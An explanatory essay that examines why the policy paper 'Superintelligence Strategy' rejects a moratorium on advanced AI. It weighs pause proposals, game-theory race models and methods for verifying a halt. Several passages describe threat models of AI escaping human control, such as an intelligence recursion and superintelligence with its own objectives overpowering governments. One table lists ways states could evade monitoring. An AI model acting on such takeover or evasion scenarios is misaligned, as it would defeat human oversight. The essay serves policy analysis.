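# Why "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium on advanced AI development

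## What the paper proposes and what it rejects

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper on advanced AI and national security that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released in March 2025 and revised in April. It covers what governments, above all those of the United States and China, should do about AI that could upset the balance of power between them. The authors recommend deterrence, controls on the spread of dangerous AI, and investment at home. Before making these recommendations, they reject three other strategies, including a moratorium on AI development, which they dismiss in a single paragraph.

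According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, Hendrycks was then the center's director, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Hendrycks still runs the center, and Wang now leads AI work at Meta.

### Superintelligence and the three threats

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a podcast interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described it more concretely as a system that outclasses the world's experts at practically everything intellectual, including weapons research and AI research. The paper mostly avoids "artificial general intelligence", a vaguer term that usually means AI near human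 level. AI abilities are too uneven for that label to be much use to policymakers. For example, models in 2024 could solve hard physics problems but miscount the r's in "strawberry".

A state could obtain an advanced AI system and use it against its rivals. Nuclear peace depends on each side's ability to strike back after a first strike. An AI that designed a reliable missile shield or made submarines detectable would take that ability away. "Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "strategic monopoly" for one state's complete dominance over its rivals through AI.

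Terrorists could do great harm with AI well short of superintelligence. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns of a similar group with an AI that guides it step by step through designing a pathogen, or that breaks into power grids and water plants for it.

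"Superintelligence Strategy" also warns of loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A society could lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another because its competitors do, or one person could release a dangerous AI agent. The route most relevant to the argument about a moratorium is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AI systems design their successors. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labor sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state running this process at full speed would very likely lose control of it. It predicts that states will be tempted anyway, because the winner might gain a strategic monopoly.

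### The three rejected strategies

Supporters of the hands-off strategy want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They oppose mandatory tests for weapons capabilities and export controls on chips, and they want American companies to keep publishing their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which let anyone run and modify the models. This would be safe enough if AI helped defenders more than attackers, but "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that it helps attackers more when the threat involves pathogens or infrastructure. An engineered virus can spread before anyone develops a cure, and the software in a water plant may go years without a security patch. Openly releasing the most capable models would make them available to the people the authors want to keep them from.

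In the monopoly strategy, a single project races to build superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy" takes its main example from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024. The paper objects that China would detect such a project and would not wait for it to finish. It argues that satellites would spot the compound in the desert, and that a rival would have good reason to attack first if it expected either to take orders from the winner or to die when the winner lost control. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks added that competition between the United States and China had become too close for anyone to assume a substantial lead.

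The argument against a moratorium goes by quickly. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Militaries want precisely the hazardous capabilities that a halt is meant to prevent, so rival powers will not hold back of their own accord.
2. Mechanisms to verify a halt are absent. Even under a treaty, each side would fear that the other was working in secret, and would carry on.
3. States break treaties that have no threat of force behind them, and some of those states would go on to attempt an intelligence recursion.
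4. Therefore a voluntary moratorium is "more an aspiration than a viable plan".

"Superintelligence Strategy" considers two proposals for a moratorium, both of which it describes as voluntary. One is an immediate halt. Under the other, development continues until a test finds that a model can do something hazardous, such as hack or operate on its own, and then the major powers stop.

The premise that militaries want dangerous capabilities is a stronger objection to a conditional halt than to an immediate one. Under a conditional halt, a test showing that a model can break into foreign networks is supposed to trigger the halt, but a general would see the same result as evidence that the model is useful. An immediate halt would come before anyone had the capability, so a military would give up only the prospect of it. That is a smaller sacrifice, though it may still be too much to ask.

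"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a treaty will not hold if nobody can check compliance or if it has no force behind it. This does not imply that a treaty must lack verification or enforcement. The paper cites a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues on how to verify AI agreements to support its claim that verification mechanisms are absent, but it does not argue that they are impossible to build. Someone could therefore accept the paper's whole paragraph on a moratorium and still favor an enforced halt, meaning a halt under an international agreement with verification and penalties for violators, as long as the means of verification could be ready in time.

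### What pause advocates were asking for

Was anyone proposing a voluntary halt? In 2023, yes. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, circulated an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. The request went first to the laboratories themselves, with a government moratorium as the fallback. Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor recalled in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wanted something far harsher in an op-ed that same month, a worldwide ban that states would be ready to enforce by air strike.)

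By the time Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were writing, though, PauseAI, an activist group started in 2023, had made a more demanding proposal. In October 2024 it called for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty setting up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval for deployments and for training runs above a certain size. Unless they could guarantee safety, they could not train general models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's.

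PauseAI (2025) revised this proposal in February 2025, a month before the paper appeared. The new version called the pause temporary and set the threshold at a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, instead of comparing systems with GPT-4. Three international summits on AI safety had by then produced nothing binding, and PauseAI wanted a new, faster treaty process that included the United States and China and gave no single country a veto. A version from April 2026 keeps the agency and the inspections, and would also let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of even a safe superhuman system (PauseAI, 2026).

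A treaty with inspectors is not a voluntary halt. PauseAI starts from much the same observation as the paper, that countries and companies will not give up a competitive advantage for long if others keep theirs, and concludes that the pause has to be global. The group also urged individual countries, especially the United States, to pause without waiting for a treaty, and "voluntary" fits that request well enough. But in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, agree that pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer.

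The premise about militaries is a weaker objection to a proposal like this than it seems, because it bears on whether the powers would sign. Once they had signed, restraint would no longer depend on each power's goodwill, and the case against a halt would have to rest mostly on objections about verification and the use of force.

PauseAI's 2025 proposal named nine ways to detect forbidden training, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centers and chip factories, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. *One year of PauseAI UK* also bases its hope of enforcement on the chip supply chain, which a few companies dominate. The 2025 proposal, however, set no penalty for violations. Da Rui and Fournes now describe the goal as "a treaty with teeth", with a standing body to enforce it, but they leave most policy drafting to other organizations.

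The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, came after the paper, in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

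The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but Hendrycks's own Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. The center's newsletter also reported that Dean Ball and other critics objected to the Statement's lack of any detail on implementation, while the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus can motivate people to work the details out. Both points seem right. The Statement mentions no inspectors or enforcer, so supporters of either a voluntary or an enforced halt could sign it, and the paper's objections apply to it only once somebody specifies how the halt would work.

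At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Hendrycks himself called for an indefinite halt to the biggest AI training runs, hours after he had stopped advising several AI companies on safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. He said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and the US midterm elections had given politicians room for blunter measures. These reasons concern American politics and do not affect the paper's premises about rival powers. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who sat on the same panel, objected that enforcing a training ban would require a surveillance state. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario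 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had asked for the milder step of slowing gains in capability so that work on the risks can keep up.

### The authors' alternative

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence instead of a moratorium. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state considering a bid for AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by more severe means, and so has reason not to try. Rivals have reason to act whether the project is going well or badly, because a superintelligence controlled by another state threatens them and an uncontrolled one threatens everyone. The authors believe that the major powers are already in roughly this position and need only recognize it, without long treaty negotiations.

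Deterrence does little against terrorists, so "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and keep the weights of dangerous models away from rogue actors. The rest of the plan, competitiveness, includes making chips and drones domestically and writing laws for AI agents. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily. He wanted states to compete in areas like robotics, chips and drones instead of superintelligence.

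Near the end, "Superintelligence Strategy" has a table that sorts policies into low, medium and high control, and it recommends the medium column in every row. In the row on risk management, acceleration without restrictions is low, the paper's plan is medium, and "Pause AI" is high, in the same column as nationalization and the AI Manhattan Project. The row on historical precedents puts the IAEA in the medium column and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, in the high column. PauseAI had asked for an agency like the IAEA, so on the paper's scale its treaty belongs somewhere between medium and high.

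"Superintelligence Strategy" says that its measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". That is accurate for AI in general, since companies would continue to train and sell models under the plan. It is less accurate for superintelligence, which the authors expect the standoff to postpone. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, but they describe ending it through a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

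## Whether rival powers would have reason to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their case against a moratorium by arguing that militaries want the capabilities it is meant to prevent, such as hacking, so each power would continue developing advanced AI whatever the other did.

Events in 2026 give this some support. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Under a conditional moratorium, a result like that is the signal to stop. The Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, and later used export controls to bar foreigners from a scaled-back version of Mythos, but neither measure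 prevented anyone from building the next model. A month after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China could hardly call for restraint in AI hacking while both were testing the best models' ability to attack.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

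Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the AI race in this form and then argue that it is the wrong game. They ask whether a purely self-interested state should try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of two identical states, first as a supporter of racing sees it and then after three revisions. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

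| Outcome for one state | Supporter of racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races, it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), although both states would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In the last column, which is a trust game, or stag hunt, each state does best by matching its rival's choice. Each side prefers a joint halt but fears being the only one to stop.

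The first revision, which makes a mutual race worse, rests on three arguments. AGI brings several separate dangers, including takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by a rival that fears losing. Learning how to make AI follow its designers' intentions would remove only the first of these. Preventing the others requires laws and international agreements, which take more time than a race allows. Racing also undermines safety research. A test for dangerous capabilities is of little use if competition keeps the developer from acting on the result, and if progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

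Supporters of racing assume that the winner could dominate everyone else, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. A state might need a very long lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own systems on its outputs. A very fast intelligence recursion could produce such a lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human would control the result.

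The argument depends mostly on the last revision, which is also the weakest. In the third column, racing is still never the worse choice, because it ties with restraint if the rival holds back and does better if the rival races. Only the increase from 3 to 5 changes that. The 5 represents the benefits of successful cooperation, which a state does not get merely by declining to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves say that verification and enforcement would make such cooperation more likely, so the table partly assumes that someone has solved those problems.

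*Superintelligence Strategy* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. It treats that case as unrealistic, because no state is bound to race and racing would itself provoke the other side. In July 2025 it was also possible to argue that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. That argument had weakened by November 2026, when the heads of Chinese AI companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself and one company, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

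### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. Instead of choosing payoffs by hand, it works out how bad a loss of control would have to be before pausing became the better choice. This makes the argument above more precise but is not an independent check on it, because Dung is one of the paper's seven authors and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

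The model has five quantities:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one state leads the other. At zero they are equal.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe (C) is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, measured in safe wins. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
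- The safety level (s) is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for one that raced.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how far luck, as opposed to capability, decides who wins. When it is small, a slight edge is nearly decisive.

The 15% risk from racing comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

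Racing against a state that has paused has the same effect as adding 1 − s to one's lead. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ, a state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and does better to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Take two equal rivals (q = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all race, with uncertainty at 0.2. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 68%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The gamble stops being worth it once C passes about 0.76. Pausing alone cuts a state's chance to about 32%, and a state would accept that only if C were above about 2.16. The expected payoffs at three values of C show the game changing:

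| Outcome for one state | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Its rival races, it pauses | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is a trust game. In the third, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Since defeat scores 0, a C of 1 means that catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably set C well above 1.

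The thresholds depend heavily on the uncertainty. Halving it to 0.1 raises them to about 1.59 and 8.86, because a state that races alone then wins about 82% of the time. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. With uncertainty back at 0.2, reducing the prize, W, to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.23 and 1.22, so doubts about whether the winner could dominate everyone matter a good deal.

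A further problem arises when the rivals are unequal. Suppose one state has a 73% chance of winning on equal terms. At uncertainty 0.2, this leader would pause once C passed 0.70, even if its rival kept racing, but the rival would keep racing against a paused leader until C reached about 1.57. Between those values, the leader stops and the rival tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

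The model is simple. It has only one round, so neither state can watch the other and respond. It has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more would make pausing harder. Both states consider catastrophe equally bad, and neither has elections or factions. Perhaps most oddly, a "pause" only slows the race, and somebody still builds superintelligence, but with no risk at all. Assuming no risk favors pausing, since no developer can promise perfect safety. But a pause in the model may also be less attractive than a real halt, under which neither side would have to fear the other's victory.

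### The paper's own estimate of the danger

"Superintelligence Strategy" puts the risk far above 15%, calling a loss of control "highly likely and the default" in a full-throttle recursion. Even a 50% risk changes the result for the same equal rivals at uncertainty 0.2. The first threshold drops just below zero, so each state would rather pause with its rival even if it thought catastrophe no worse than defeat. The second rises to about 4.6, because in the model a state that races more recklessly also moves faster. If the paper is right about the danger, the powers are probably in a trust game in which each strongly fears stopping alone.

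"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that leaders may race despite the danger. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which was three in a million. Germany had already lost the war by the time of that test.

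In the model, a leader who preferred death to defeat would have a C below zero and would usually race. Some leaders may think this way, but a slogan is weak evidence that they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that rivals also cooperated substantially during the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that, "in the absence of coordination", whether states start a recursion depends on how likely they think a loss of control is. On that account, leaders could change course if their estimate of the danger rose or if they found a way to coordinate.

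The premise that rivals would gain by continuing is strongest for hacking and other abilities well short of superintelligence. A state can use a model that breaks into foreign networks, keep it secret and switch it off. The state keeps the benefit for itself, so a prisoner's dilemma is a fair description. Superintelligence that nobody controls is no use to any army, so the premise would mostly not apply to a ban on superintelligence alone. But the lesser abilities may lead to superintelligence. A state could take a series of steps that each looked useful and manageable, and end up in a recursion of AI improving AI that it would never have chosen outright.

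Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further than Roussel and colleagues. He argues that superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces, so no country has an interest in building it or in anyone else building it. If he is right, no country could win the race safely. In the model, a state certain that racing would end in catastrophe would pause whatever its rival did, and would hardly need a treaty. Miotti wants a treaty because most policymakers do not yet see the danger this way.

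Under Miotti's proposal, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and bring other countries into an agreement to do the same. Members would respond to violations by outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Like PauseAI, Miotti counts on the narrow chip supply chain to make monitoring possible, but warns that better algorithms and hardware could make it impossible within a few years. Miotti admits that the proposal has little support in Washington and replies that people once said the same about nuclear nonproliferation. The comparison is limited because the nonproliferation regime let the leading powers keep their bombs, while this agreement would require them to give up superintelligence.

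### What governments said in 2026

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing, among other evidence, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. Most of their evidence predates 2025, and the trend since then has been uneven. According to Axios, the White House denounced regulation of new models for more than a year, then in spring 2026 began debating how to regulate them.

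In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His warning is close to the objection in "Superintelligence Strategy", but he concluded that slowing AI would take "more than good intentions". In November he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control of AI. He wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

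Neither the UN nor Britain can halt the race between the two leading powers. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that China backs a UN-led framework and says no single country or company can deal with AI risks alone. China also wants an equal say in the rules. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes the Foreign Ministry's sharp rebuke after Amodei described AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian regimes. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

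Days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. China's short record of the meeting added little. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

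*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence" dialogue. These were the most concrete results of the year, and both could help in a trust game, where each side needs to know what the other is thinking. But they don't limit what anyone may train, and neither government offered in any of these statements to stop if the other would.

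## Whether a halt could be verified

The second premise of the paper's case against a moratorium is that "the absence of verification mechanisms" would make a treaty unenforceable. It was fair to say in March 2025 that these mechanisms were absent, since no international body was inspecting AI data centers. But a treaty would take time to negotiate, and its parties could develop ways to verify compliance in the meantime.

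### What the cited source found

"Superintelligence Strategy" cites one source for the claim, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024). They looked for ways to detect forbidden training runs, such as those above a FLOP limit, and forbidden data centers. They found ten methods and a way to evade each.

| Method | How a state might evade it | What is still missing |
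|---|---|---|
| **Usable alone** | | |
| Satellite and aerial images | Bury the data center, hide its cooling | Little; states already monitor other activities this way |
| Whistleblowers | Secrecy, small teams | Little; other fields use them |
| Energy monitoring | Mask the power use, build inside a power plant | Work linking power use to AI training |
| Customs data | Make chips at home, use older chips | Little; the US already monitors chip exports |
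| Financial intelligence | Shell companies | Little; other fields use it |
| **Needing access** | | |
| Data center inspections | Hide chips, doctor the logs | Agreed standards |
| Chip factory inspections | Hide production | Agreed standards |
| AI developer inspections | Hide code, use an unregistered organization | Agreed standards |
| **Built into chips** | | |
| Location tracking | Alter the chip, fake its location | The hardware |
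| Automatic reporting of misuse | Alter the chip's software, spread out the training | The hardware and its software |

The methods a state can use alone work best for detecting large physical objects. AI chips give off so much heat that an infrared satellite could spot a big data center even if its owner had disguised the building. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

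Inspectors might be able to verify a halt if the host country let them in. They would check the chips' identifiers against a declared inventory and read logs of the chips' activity. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year to count warheads and check bombers. Counting chips is similar, but detecting a forbidden training run is harder and would probably require chips that keep trustworthy logs of their own activity.

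Some verification methods would be built into the chips themselves. Nvidia has made graphics cards that detect when their owner is mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and a chip might report forbidden AI training in a similar way. These methods need more development than the others, and the chips already in circulation don't have them.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that some verification methods are ready to use and others need research. They consider none of them foolproof, but expect several together to cover one another's gaps. For example, a buried data center still draws power, which could reveal it. These findings support the claim that no complete system existed, but not an "absence" of mechanisms. Anyone who followed the citation would probably be more hopeful about verification than someone who read only the sentence citing it.

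In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a halt, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that verifying many agreements was probably feasible, even very soon, if governments wanted it enough. The vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of development, but they thought physical access could often replace the missing technology. Until chips have built-in location verification, for example, inspectors can count them and install security cameras. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite this report, but in a different chapter, where they argue that states in a MAIM standoff would have an incentive to adopt verification.

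### Verification in the paper's own plan

Much of "Superintelligence Strategy" depends on verification. For nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues want a license for every sale of high-end chips, visits by enforcement officers, and tamper-evident cameras in data centers. They say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. A chip could estimate its location by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it was in an unauthorized country. It could also require permission before its owner switched from running models to training them.

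"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests using AI inspectors in the standoff between the great powers. An AI would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. Human inspectors could not do this as easily because they might learn or leak secrets. The paper calls the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

Some of these measures are consistent with the premise that a halt would be hard to verify. The chip controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and "Superintelligence Strategy" says that the software features are not meant to be perfectly secure. Measures that would stop terrorists might not stop China or the United States, and a halt has to hold against both. But the AI inspectors are meant for those two countries. If the inspectors could confirm that a rival's data center was not running an intelligence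 recursion, they could presumably also confirm that it was observing a halt.

The claim about satellites is probably too confident. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centers to be hard to find and would rather track chips than search for them. However, "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues use this estimate to show that a state could not easily protect a project from sabotage, but it also means that a state could not quickly hide a very large project from inspectors.

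Hendrycks returned to verification six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his center. They say that recent work gives an "early yet promising picture" of how verification could be done, but that states will not rush to do it "without a strong cause". Deterrence would supply that cause, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let its rivals see that a data center is harmless.

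This replaces the original premise with a new one, that states could build verification mechanisms but lack a motive. The new premise is easier to believe, and nuclear arms control gives it some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections while each could destroy the other. But states could have motives other than deterrence. Many countries that have never threatened one another admit inspectors to their chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Fear of losing control of AI might be motive enough, if governments felt it strongly.

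### Designs for a verified halt

Since "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, several groups have described how an agreement might be verified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use. One is security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to get past all of them, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has had little testing.

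MIRI went further and drafted a treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the limit PauseAI had proposed, and lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

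To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption and surprise inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring hardware was ready. Both leading powers would also run their own checks, since neither would trust the other's word.

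Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at once. They also said the political will did not exist, and suggested starting with transparency measures and working up to the full agreement. They thought delay was risky because chips would spread and states might build secret facilities in the meantime.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario with a later and shorter halt. As Gan (2026) summarizes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. MIRI's team would stop much sooner,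 before anyone has an AI that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as what they train.

### Better algorithms and hidden research

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which would put it below even the original threshold for monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If governments kept lowering the threshold to compensate, they would eventually have to monitor home computers.

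MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research. This is the least familiar part of the proposal and the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft's lead author, lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding covert projects, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and sting operations. Twelve, such as resident auditors and AI that reviews a company's code, apply to organizations that have declared themselves. Five check what declared chips are doing, and the last three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from existing or spreading. Some of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

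Small experiments are the main difficulty in verifying a halt. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers need more compute to learn which ones are useful. Inspectors could also check the code for every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still make a discovery, but it could not easily use it in the largest data centers.

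Few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so interviews and whistleblowing are practical ways to verify a halt. That advantage disappears if AI takes over the research, because a covert project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

A state could also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly train a large model, so inspectors cannot ignore smaller facilities. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, which would be enough for sending text to users but not for the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training.

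These measures would not stop every violation. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to obey the law. That would slow progress a great deal without ending it. Enforcement could also be highly intrusive. The listed measures include polygraphs, monitoring software on researchers' computers and secured workplaces without personal phones, which lends some support to Max Hodak's complaint that enforcing a training ban would require a surveillance state. Scher accepts that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for repression, though whistleblower programs carry little of that risk.

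### How long a verified pause could last

Detecting cheating helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan, an economist, models how that time changes during a pause. In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes development. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its earlier progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. If it restarted a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have far more chips than at the start to close the same gap.

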